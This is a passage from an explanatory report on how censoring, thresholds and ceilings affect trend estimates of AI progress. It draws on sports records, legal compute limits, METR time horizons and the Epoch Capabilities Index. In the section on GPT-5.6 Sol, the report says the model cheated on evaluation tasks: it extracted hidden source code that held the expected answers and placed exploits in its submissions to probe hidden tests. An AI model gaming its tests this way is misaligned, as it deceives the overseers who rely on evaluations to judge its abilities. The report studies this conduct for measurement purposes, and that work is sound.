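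A list of records gives exact values only for the models that set them. Every other model was no better than the record at the time, so its value is left-censored at that record. Smith (1988) used this idea to forecast athletics records, modeling each year's best performance as a trend plus random scatter. A year with a new record contributes the density at that record to the likelihood, and a year without one contributes the probability that its best performance did not beat the standing record.

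The same likelihood applies to the invented models. A, C, E and F set records, so their values are known exactly. B's value is at most 25.2, D's at most 25.9 and G's at most 26.7. Assuming normal scatter, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.54 and reaches 26.71 in year 3. The line through the four records alone has almost the same slope, 0.556, but reaches 26.90. Including the limits therefore mainly improves the level, which is now close to the 26.75 from the complete data. The expected values for B, D and G are 25.07, 25.72 and 26.52, all within 0.1 of the true ones.

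Readings of "no better than the record" can reveal a slowdown, unlike readings of "at least the ceiling". If the old trend continues, a model released at year 3.5 has only a 2% chance of failing to beat F. Each later failure lowers the likelihood of the old trend, so a fit that allows for a bend will start to show one.

The method requires knowing how many attempts failed and when. If a list shows only the records and not how many other models came out between them, the failures are truncated rather than censored. Smith avoids this problem by using yearly bests, since every year has exactly one. A tracker of AI models could likewise use the best new model of each quarter. The fitted trend would then describe the best of each quarter's releases, so it would also rise with the number of competitors.

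Smith applied his method to the mile and the marathon, and found a linear trend for the mile. The mile record kept falling steadily for another decade, to 3:43.13 in 1999, and then stopped. According to the sports magazine Outside, the 2000s were the first decade without a new men's mile record since modern record-keeping began. So a trend that fits past records well may not continue.

*When might we see a marathon world record* (Significance, 2014) applied Smith's model to the men's marathon from 1988 to 2014, a period with ten world records. It assumed a linear trend in speed, with Gumbel scatter. It forecast that the best time of the year would fall below two hours between 2030 and 2037, and that the world record might do so a few years earlier. It left out older data, which would have reduced the statistical error, because the population of top runners had changed so much. People who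 track AI models face the same choice when they pick a starting date.

Forecasts can also greatly underestimate progress. Science News' *Setting Records Randomly* compares forecasts of the 1997 records in six running events with the actual records, which were faster than forecast in five of the six. In the 10,000 metres, the forecast improvement on the 1982 record was about 4 seconds, and the actual improvement was nearly 55 seconds.

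Trends are hard to estimate from sports records partly because records improve even when the athletes do not. *Modelling record times in sport with extreme value methods* (2016) develops ways to estimate the underlying trend separately from this automatic improvement.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws create censored measurements of training compute. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which it treats as posing systemic risk unless the provider successfully argues otherwise. If a notification becomes public, outsiders learn that the model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, even when the developer discloses nothing else. Frontier AI laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

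The absence of a notification is harder to interpret, because it shows that the model is below the limit only if the law applied to the developer and the developer complied. Otherwise the value is missing. Developers might also keep a model just under a limit to avoid the obligations, in which case the law changes the quantity that notifications are used to measure.

A yes-or-no answer is most informative when the limit is near the trend. The true line for the invented models is at 26.8 in year 3, so a notice that G had passed 25 would add almost nothing. A limit of 26 is more useful because A to D fall below it and E to G above it. These seven answers show that the trend crossed 26 roughly between D's release and E's, and the true line does cross then, at year 1.67.

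Data that record only whether each model exceeded a single limit do not show how steeply the trend crossed it. If two lines cross a limit of 26 on the same date, one with a slope of 0.6 and scatter of 0.2 gives every model the same chance of exceeding the limit as one with a slope of 0.3 and scatter of 0.1. The data determine only the ratio of slope to scatter, and Amemiya notes this restriction for yes-or-no data in general.

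A second limit solves this problem, because the distance between the two limits is known. In the invented series, C is the first model above 25.5, at year 1, and F is the first above 26.5, at year 2.5. One order of magnitude in 1.5 years is a slope of 0.67, or 4.6x a year. The first model past a limit usually lies above the trend, so it crosses the limit before the trend does. If it crosses early by about the same amount of time at both limits, the error largely cancels out of the slope.

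The dates when models first passed the two legal limits give a rough estimate of real compute growth. Using Epoch AI data, Kumar and Manning (2025) found in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that no model was above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2022 and four were at the end of 2023. If GPT-4 was the first, the limit was passed in March 2023. The largest 2024 model in their data used 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, but two models had passed 10²⁶ by April 2025. Compute therefore took between 1.8 and 2.1 years to grow tenfold, or 3.0x to 3.6x a year. That is slower than the 5x from Epoch AI's fitted line, but it depends on only two releases. If a model had passed the second limit 1.5 years after the first, the estimate would have been 4.6x.

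The crossing date also needs a definition. Under the EU's law, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the limit, or of learning that it will. A notification can therefore come before the model's release, and mixing notification dates with release dates in one series would distort the estimated growth rate.

Counting the models above a limit uses more data than dating the first crossing, but the count can grow faster just because developers release more models of the same size. A cumulative count never falls unless someone revises the data, and it stops responding to growth in compute once nearly every frontier model exceeds the limit. The invented series has two releases a year, so from then on the count rises by two a year whether compute is growing 4x or 40x. Counts at several limits are more informative because together they show how the models are distributed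 by size.

### Forecasts of how many models will exceed a limit

Kumar and Manning forecast these counts up to 2028 by projecting the total compute available for AI and dividing it among models of different sizes. They assumed the total would grow by about 4.1x a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed outside projection of 3.4x and the historical growth in total training compute of 6.3x, with the projection given three times the weight. They assigned 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training released models. The rest covers research experiments and running finished models.

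Kumar and Manning divided the training compute using the pattern among 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023, in which each tenfold band of model size took roughly ten times as much compute as the band below it. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra, the largest, accounted for 90% of all the training compute in the data. To set the size of the largest model in the simulation, they drew its share of the year's training compute from a range of about 5% to 50%. They then drew models at random within each band until the models' compute added up to the band's total. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, and the table gives the median and, in brackets, the 90% interval.

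| Year | Above 10²⁵ by year-end | Above 10²⁶ by year-end | Above 10²⁷ by year-end | New models within 10x of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

For the fixed limits, each year adds more models than the year before, although the percentage growth slows. A regulator that raised the limit tenfold would delay a given count by about two years. The median count above 10²⁶ reaches 47 in 2027, about the same as the count above 10²⁵ in 2025, and it reaches 81 in 2028, compared with 77 above 10²⁵ in 2026.

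Kumar and Manning checked the method against data from 2020 to 2023, and their 90% intervals contained every observed count. They had set the method's assumptions using data from the same years, which weakens this support. Some intervals were also wide, such as 36 to 128 models above 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2023, when the actual count was 54. Their median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 24 in Epoch AI's data.

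An observed count may not show whether a forecast was right. For example, Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in September 2026, so the known count above 10²⁷ was zero. That is within the forecast's interval for the end of 2026, but undisclosed models could make the real count higher.

The forecast counts differ from the number of models that a law will cover. Gaps in the database make the forecasts too low, although less so near the frontier. Laws may also cover companies that modify another developer's model. But the EU's rules do not apply to models available only outside the EU, and may not apply to image and video generators. Kumar and Manning took the 10²⁶ limit from a US export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration abandoned soon after they published. Their forecast for that limit is still relevant to the state laws, which differ in scope.

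Kumar and Manning also considered replacing fixed limits with one that moves with the largest model. For example, a regulator could cover every new model that uses at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one so far. The median forecast then stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, which would make a regulator's workload much easier to plan.

This stability follows largely from the method's assumptions. In a typical run, the largest model uses about 16% of the year's training compute, and all the models within a factor of ten of it, including the largest, use 90%, or 5.6 times as much as the largest alone. If their sizes are spread evenly on the log scale, they average 39% of the largest, so there are about 14 of them. Total compute cancels out, so the count would be the same at any growth rate. The count would change if compute became more concentrated in a few developers' largest models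 or more widely spread, but the forecast holds the range of possible concentration fixed from 2025 on.

A moving limit also depends on the running maximum, so an error in the maximum causes an error in the limit. With F as the largest of the invented models, the limit would be 25.7. The eighth model, at 28.0, would raise it to 27.0. If the 28.0 was a mistake and the true value was 27.1, the limit should have been 26.1, and a new model at 26.9 would be wrongly exempt from the rules until someone corrected the record.

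## The upper limit of a test: METR's time horizons

The upper limit of a capability test is less sharp than a legal compute threshold, which splits models cleanly into those above and below it. As a model's estimated time horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in METR's suite, the estimate becomes less reliable well before METR reports it as "at least" some value.

### From task results to a horizon

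METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite contains 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Typically about four people attempt each task, and its length is the geometric mean of the working times of those who succeed. According to Fithian, these times were unavailable or unreliable for 29% of the tasks, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

The model then attempts each task six to eight times, and software scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

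P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

At *t* = *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate *p* follows from the same curve:

*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, and about 1 hour 10 minutes if β is 0.6.

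METR estimates *h* and β separately for each model, by choosing the pair that maximizes

Σ *w* × [*S* × ln P + (1 − *S*) × ln(1 − P)]

where the sum runs over the tasks and *S* is the share of attempts the model passed. The weight *w* is one divided by the square root of the family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. Release dates appear nowhere in the calculation, which means the method does not build in the exponential trend.

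Repeating a task gives less information than adding a new one. METR reports, for example, that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's bootstrap accounts for this by resampling tasks as well as attempts.

### Why the estimate needs failures

If a model passed every attempt at every task, a larger *h* would always fit better and there would be no finite estimate. Failures on long tasks limit the estimate. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and harder ones that it cannot, to bracket its ability.

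The suite has few tasks at the hard end. Most of the tasks used for the original horizons took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and no task in the 1.1 suite is longer than 30 hours.

A hypothetical test suite shows how gradually the limit takes effect. It has ten unrelated tasks at each of eleven lengths, doubling from 1 minute to about 17 hours. A model with a true β of 1 attempts each task once. The table's last two columns give the approximate factor by which the 95% interval extends in each direction.

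| True 50% horizon | Success on the longest tasks | Interval factor, slope estimated | Interval factor, slope known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 hours | 20% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 17 hours | 50% | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 68 hours | 80% | 11 | 2.8 |

The interval hardly changes until the horizon nears the length of the longest tasks. At a horizon of 68 hours, it runs from about 6 hours to more than 700, but the fitting procedure still produces a number without any warning. Assuming the slope is known would give a much narrower interval from the same results, because the assumption supplies information that the missing failures would have provided.

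### Claude Opus 4.6 near the limit

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Lee reports a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, which extends by a factor of 2.4 below the estimate and 5.5 above it. The upper side is wider because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures to limit the estimate from above.

METR's other figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes for this model, and therefore a β of about 0.6. With that slope, the chance of success is 37% on a 30-hour task and falls to 20% at about 120 hours. Much of the lower half of the curve therefore covers tasks longer than any in the suite, and its position depends on assuming that success declines there as it does on shorter tasks.

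A March 2026 note on METR's website reports tests of how much the estimate depends on such choices. The figure for a shared slope in the table below is calculated from the note's other results.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes turned into successes | 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
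| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

All of these values lie within the 95% interval and below the standard estimate, so near the limit the true value might be lower than that estimate as well as higher.

Turning failures on easy tasks into successes lowered the model's 50% horizon, even though it strictly improved the model's record. A failure on a very easy task has a large effect on the fit. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success, one failure reduces the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a failure on a task with even odds. A shallower curve reduces these large penalties, but for a strong model it also crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without the easy failures, the curve became steeper, the 50% horizon fell by a quarter and the 80% horizon almost doubled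 to over 2 hours.

METR also tried curves with thicker tails, curves that level off just below 100% and smoothing methods that assume no particular formula. Reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. The version with one shared slope predicted best. Fithian later confirmed that it was more accurate than METR's standard version on 11 of 12 measures. For Claude Opus 4.6, the shared slope reduces the horizon by about 30%. Neither test can show which curve is right beyond 30 hours, because there are no results for tasks that long.

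**Private tasks.** METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Most of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning engineering tasks in a set called RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5, the previous version, failed one of these tasks on every attempt and passed another on a quarter of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 passed both every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR's note instead attributes the drop to the influence of a few tasks and the model's strength at optimisation problems.

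The choice of tasks also affects how fast progress appears. Lee notes that the standard estimate is twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI released two months earlier. If GPT-5.2's horizon of about 6 hours changed by no more than 10% on private tasks, the gain would be between a tenth and a third instead of a doubling.

Task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded lengths are more likely to be overestimates, because the highest measurements in a group tend to have positive errors. This raises the estimated horizons of models whose horizons are close to the longest task lengths in the suite.

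The note corrects for this noise with SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds random errors to the task lengths, refits the curve many times and measures how the average horizon changes. It then extrapolates back to estimate the horizon without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, doubling the variance of the noise raised the fitted horizon by about 56%, so the correction divides the original estimate by 1.56. This correction is rough, because the increase ranged from nothing to 150% in individual simulations. In some simulations, a flexible curve with no fixed formula never fell to 50% within the suite. Those data supported only a lower bound on the horizon, although the standard formula still gives a finite value.

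A simpler check capped every task length at 8 hours. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours. METR takes this as evidence that grossly overestimated lengths for the longest tasks are not causing the long horizons. But a horizon above 8 hours in the capped data is also longer than every task, so it comes from extending the curve.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software included a regularisation penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This error tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so correcting it cut recent models' values by up to 20%. The error would have mattered less if the suite had contained more tasks that those models failed.

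ErnestScribbler's reanalysis included the uncertainty in the human times, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The suite's limit of 16 hours might then really be 7 or 37. Such an error would not change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not rule out that more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

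### "At least 16 hours"

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the same day.

The stated minimum of 16 hours for Mythos Preview is a weaker bound than a notification that a model has passed a legal compute limit, because the bootstrap interval includes lower values and the true horizon could be below 16 hours. The interval's upper end is 6.5 times its lower end, compared with 13 times for Claude Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview has the higher reading. The width of a bootstrap interval is therefore an imperfect guide to how close a model is to the test's upper limit, since resampling the existing tasks doesn't measure how a model would do on longer ones.

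The reading is also weak evidence about whether progress sped up. If the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was on trend, then with a doubling time of four months the trend would reach 16 hours less than two months later. Mythos Preview's result is therefore about what steady growth would produce, but it is also compatible with much faster growth.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the claim that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart. He argues that the suite has plenty of headroom if the standard is 80% or 95% success, and that a 50% success rate is little evidence of reliability. He is right about the headroom, since the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would need almost four doublings to reach 16 hours. A tracker based on 80% horizons can therefore continue for longer than one based on 50% horizons.

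But the 80% horizon can't replace the 50% horizon, because a model can become more reliable on hour-long tasks without getting better at day-long ones. The 80% figure is also sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. For much higher success rates, the suite has too few very short tasks. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more of them, and that the results would depend heavily on the method and on any broken tasks.

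### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

In June 2026, scoring attempts became a bigger problem than the suite's upper limit. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with its usual agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that specified the expected answer to one task. In another case, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

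The horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard method) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Discard | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | – |

At a doubling time of four months, the gap between 11.3 and 71 hours equals almost eleven months of progress, and the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about eighteen. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

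Counting cheating as failure is a reasonable way to measure what the model accomplished within the rules, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts treats them as missing at random, which is doubtful if the model cheats more often on tasks it finds hard. Under all three treatments, undetected cheating still credits the model with work it did not do.

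Cheating is a separate problem from the ceiling, because models can cheat on tasks far below it. Longer tasks would help measure a model that solves every task in the suite without cheating, but they would not settle how to score an attempt that broke the rules. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can influence how often models cheat. Clearer instructions and fewer exploitable bugs could therefore improve the measurement even without longer tasks.

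The two problems can still combine. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. This made the suite easier to exhaust, which is why the interval's upper end reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess the risks of a single model, but someone tracking the trend can't use the conclusion as new evidence about it, because the conclusion is partly based on the trend.

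### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR extended its tests in a capability update of 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The update includes more open-ended tasks as well as the much longer ones. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

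The longer tasks raise the test's upper limit, but their lengths may be harder to establish. The press account describes them as "estimated" to take people far longer. If these estimates are only as accurate as METR's earlier ones, a task that an expert puts at 100 hours could easily take 25 or 400, so the scale would be less accurate at the top.

The evaluation-design task has a floor problem, because a result of no useful designs is left-censored, like GPT-2's score of 0% on FrontierMath. METR can't put a comparison of judgment quality on the time-horizon chart without connecting it to a task length and a definition of success.

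With longer tasks, METR could replace Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours" with an ordinary estimate, but only if it tests that same model, rather than a newer one, and the model fails often enough. Running Claude Opus 4.6 on more tasks beyond its 50% point would likewise narrow its wide interval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR would also have to prevent cheating or decide how to score it.

If a developer withdraws a model before METR can test it on longer tasks, the old bound may remain the best measurement of its time horizon. When the 1.1 suite replaced the original, METR (2026) re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had them, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

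### How a tracker should enter these results

Mythos Preview raises the running maximum of the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to "at least 16 hours". GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't change the maximum, because its horizon is 11.3 hours under METR's standard method. If the analyst discarded Sol's cheating attempts instead, the maximum would rise to 71 hours. That is just over two doublings above 16 hours, so a doubtful scoring decision could create a record that lasts for many months. A tracker should therefore score all models by the same method and show the alternative result separately.

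A trend fit should treat Mythos Preview's time horizon as at least 16 hours, rather than exactly 16, and should also allow for measurement error. Suppose models scatter around the trend by 0.2 log units, and a candidate trend line is at 10 hours on the model's release date. If measurements were exact, the chance of a reading of at least 16 hours would be 15%. The interval from 8.5 to 55 hours suggests a further measurement error of about 0.2 log units, which raises the chance to 24%. The reading is therefore weaker evidence against a slow trend than a firm bound would be.

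METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 needs similar treatment, even though it is not a lower bound. Its interval implies an error of about 0.3 log units, so the fit should give it less weight than the estimate for a model whose horizon is well within the suite's range. An analyst who adjusts only the estimates reported as "at least" some value will treat the last few estimates below the limit as much more precise than they are.

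The safest choice is to fit the line without GPT-5.6 Sol and then show how each scoring method changes the result. In a series with the same dates as the seven invented models, raising the last value from 11.3 to 71 hours would increase the estimated yearly growth factor by about half, and raising it to 270 hours would double the factor. Averaging the three horizons would hide this disagreement and would not match any consistent scoring method.

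The series also has gaps where METR never tested a model. A full evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one or two weeks, including repairs to the test software and human review of suspicious attempts. As of August 2026, the latest addition to the measurements page was still Mythos Preview, from May. Missing horizons for models such as GPT-5.5 matter because they fall at the end of the series, where points have the most leverage on the fitted trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, from the same family, had the top score on another measure, the ECI, in April.

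As with undisclosed compute, a skipped record delays the running maximum, and a skipped model can move the fitted slope either way. Gaps may have causes other than limited staff time. METR says it publishes a horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. Such an estimate becomes harder to produce as more models exceed the suite or cheat, so horizons could go missing because they are high. A tracker should therefore list every known frontier model with its release date and record why any horizon is missing, to separate gaps due to lack of time from those caused by the test.

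## Joining many benchmarks into one longer scale

METR extended its scale by writing longer tasks. Analysts can also build a long scale from existing tests, using models that took both an easy test and a hard one to link the two. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with dozens of benchmarks. A model that scores near the maximum on the easy tests still gets informative scores on the hard ones, so the index reaches its ceiling later than any single test, although each link adds some error.

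### The model behind the index

Ho and colleagues describe each AI model by its capability *C*, and each benchmark by its difficulty *D* and slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores came close to the actual ones. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

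A small invented example shows how the joining works. The easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| S | not taken | 73% | 4 |

The easy test puts Q at 2 and R at 3. Their scores on the hard test, 27% and 50%, fit a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. S's score of 73% then implies a capability of 4, four units above P, although P and S have no test in common.

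This result depends heavily on R's score on the easy test. If that score had shifted by chance by two percentage points in either direction, S's capability would have been estimated at 3.3 or 5.1 instead of 4. A real fit spreads such errors over many models, but only a few models may have been tested on both the old benchmarks and the newest ones.

The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65.

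The published index instead fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, 20 points apart. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer fitting procedure that gives a range of plausible values for every model except these two. If new results showed that the two models were closer in capability than Epoch AI had thought, they would stay 20 points apart and all the other distances would grow.

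Ho and colleagues compared their scale with METR's time horizons. Capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

One number per model is still a simplification. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The forum post *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a more extreme example. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on expert science questions, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single scale can reproduce both rankings. A model's position on the index therefore depends partly on which tests it was run on. The weighting of the tests is also somewhat arbitrary,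 since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

### Lost resolution near 0% and 100%

A benchmark distinguishes well only between models whose capability is near its difficulty. The table below is for a test of 100 questions with a slope of 1. The last column gives the sampling error in the score, converted into units of capability.

| Capability minus difficulty | Score | Gain from one more unit of capability | Standard error of capability |
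|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 23 points | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 15 points | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 7 points | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 3 points | 0.47 |
| 4 | 98% | 1 point | 0.75 |

A rise from 95% to 98% is therefore as much progress as a rise from 50% to 73%, but it is much harder to tell from luck. A perfect score is a censored measurement because it gives only a lower limit on capability. With 95% confidence, a model that answers all 100 questions correctly is at least 3.5 units above the test's difficulty, but it could be 5 or 50 units above. A score of zero is also censored, giving only an upper limit of 3.5 units below the test's difficulty at the same confidence.

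Epoch AI's procedure replaces scores of 0% with 0.1% and scores of 100% with 99.9%, then uses them like any other scores instead of treating them as limits. This resembles substituting the limit for a censored value, but combining each model's results from several tests reduces the harm.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower its real ceiling. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a model that always gives the right answer scores about 95%. When a model improves from 3 to 5 units above the benchmark's difficulty, its score rises from 90.5% to 94.4%, and a fit that assumes a ceiling of 100% gives a gain of 0.6 units instead of 2. Progress therefore seems to slow as models approach this lower ceiling. Guessing has a similar effect at the bottom of the scale, because random answers to questions with four options still score about 25%.

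A benchmark with a steeper slope distinguishes more finely between models, but over a narrower range of capability. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. The record on the index rose by 11 points in the nine months after GPT-5. At that pace, the frontier would cross ARC-AGI's useful range in less than a year and WeirdML's in a little over two. This fits Epoch AI's statement in *Interpreting ECI* that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

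Test designers face the same choice when they write questions. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty make a test precise over a narrow range. Questions of widely varying difficulty extend the range but leave fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier unless the test is longer.

### The hardest tests and revised scores

The top of the scale depends on the newest and hardest benchmarks, which are also the least well measured. When such a benchmark comes out, most models score near zero, which reveals little about how far their capability falls below the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks for this reason.

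Suppose a new test has a true difficulty of 5 and a slope of 1.5. The best existing model, with a capability of 3, scores 4.7%. An analyst with too little data to estimate the slope might assume it is 1, which would put the difficulty at 6. The next model to score 50% would get an estimated capability of 6 instead of 5. After more models score in the middle of the range, the estimated difficulty would fall to 5, and that model's estimated capability would fall with it. Capability estimates for the first models to do well on a new test are therefore at particular risk of being revised down later.

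The seven invented models show what revisions do to a tracker if we treat their values as capability scores.

| Revision | Records | Maximum at year 3 | Fitted slope | Line at year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, C, E, F | 26.7 | 0.564 | 26.75 |
| F and G fall by 0.3 | A, C, E, F | 26.4 | 0.457 | 26.50 |
| Only F falls by 0.3 | A, C, E, F, G | 26.6 | 0.521 | 26.64 |
| All seven fall by 0.3 | A, C, E, F | 26.4 | 0.564 | 26.45 |
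| Distances from A grow by 10% | A, C, E, F | 26.85 | 0.621 | 26.90 |

Revising F and G alone lowers the slope by almost a fifth, and the newest models are also the most likely to depend on a new test. Lowering F alone makes G a record after the fact.

A similar revision erased a record on the real index in 2026. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. In the later edition of the scores, GPT-5.5 Pro had gained about a point and was slightly ahead. Either Epoch AI had added results for GPT-5.5 Pro or the joint fit had changed.

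Such a shift can also create false growth. Someone who recorded 160 for the top OpenAI model in June and 161.29 a few months later would see an increase of more than a point with no new model. To avoid this, a tracker should take all scores from one edition and recalculate the whole series when a new edition comes out.

It is also uncertain how well the index will work once today's hard tests saturate. A reader of the announcement *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* objected that it left out models from before 2023. Extending the series back through tests that have since saturated would have shown how the method handles saturation. The index requires four mid-range scores, so a model with near-perfect scores on almost every test would be left out until harder tests were available.

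### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to distinguish reliably and are near the highest level the benchmark allows. If the scores are close together but could still rise, it calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model might end. Older benchmarks were more often saturated. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but benchmarks written by experts were less prone to saturation.

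Their measure of saturation compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap:

saturation index = e^(−(gap / standard error)²)

An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the error. To prevent a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its number of questions. For example, if the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test of 10,000 questions, the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With the full number of questions, the two-point gap is 4.5 standard errors and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number for all benchmarks, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although their ranking changed little.

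The index also can't distinguish a saturated benchmark from one where progress has stalled, because it takes the highest observed score as the ceiling. Scores of 42% and 40% on the same test would give an index of 0.92, higher than scores of 90% and 88% would give, even though they leave far more room for improvement. The finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore more reliable than the exact count of 29.

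The transcripts from a saturated test, which record how a model worked through each task, may still contain useful information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on past data. For each half-year, the researchers took the questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. They then tried to predict newer models' performance on harder questions, using only the transcripts of those newer models' correct answers to the easy questions.

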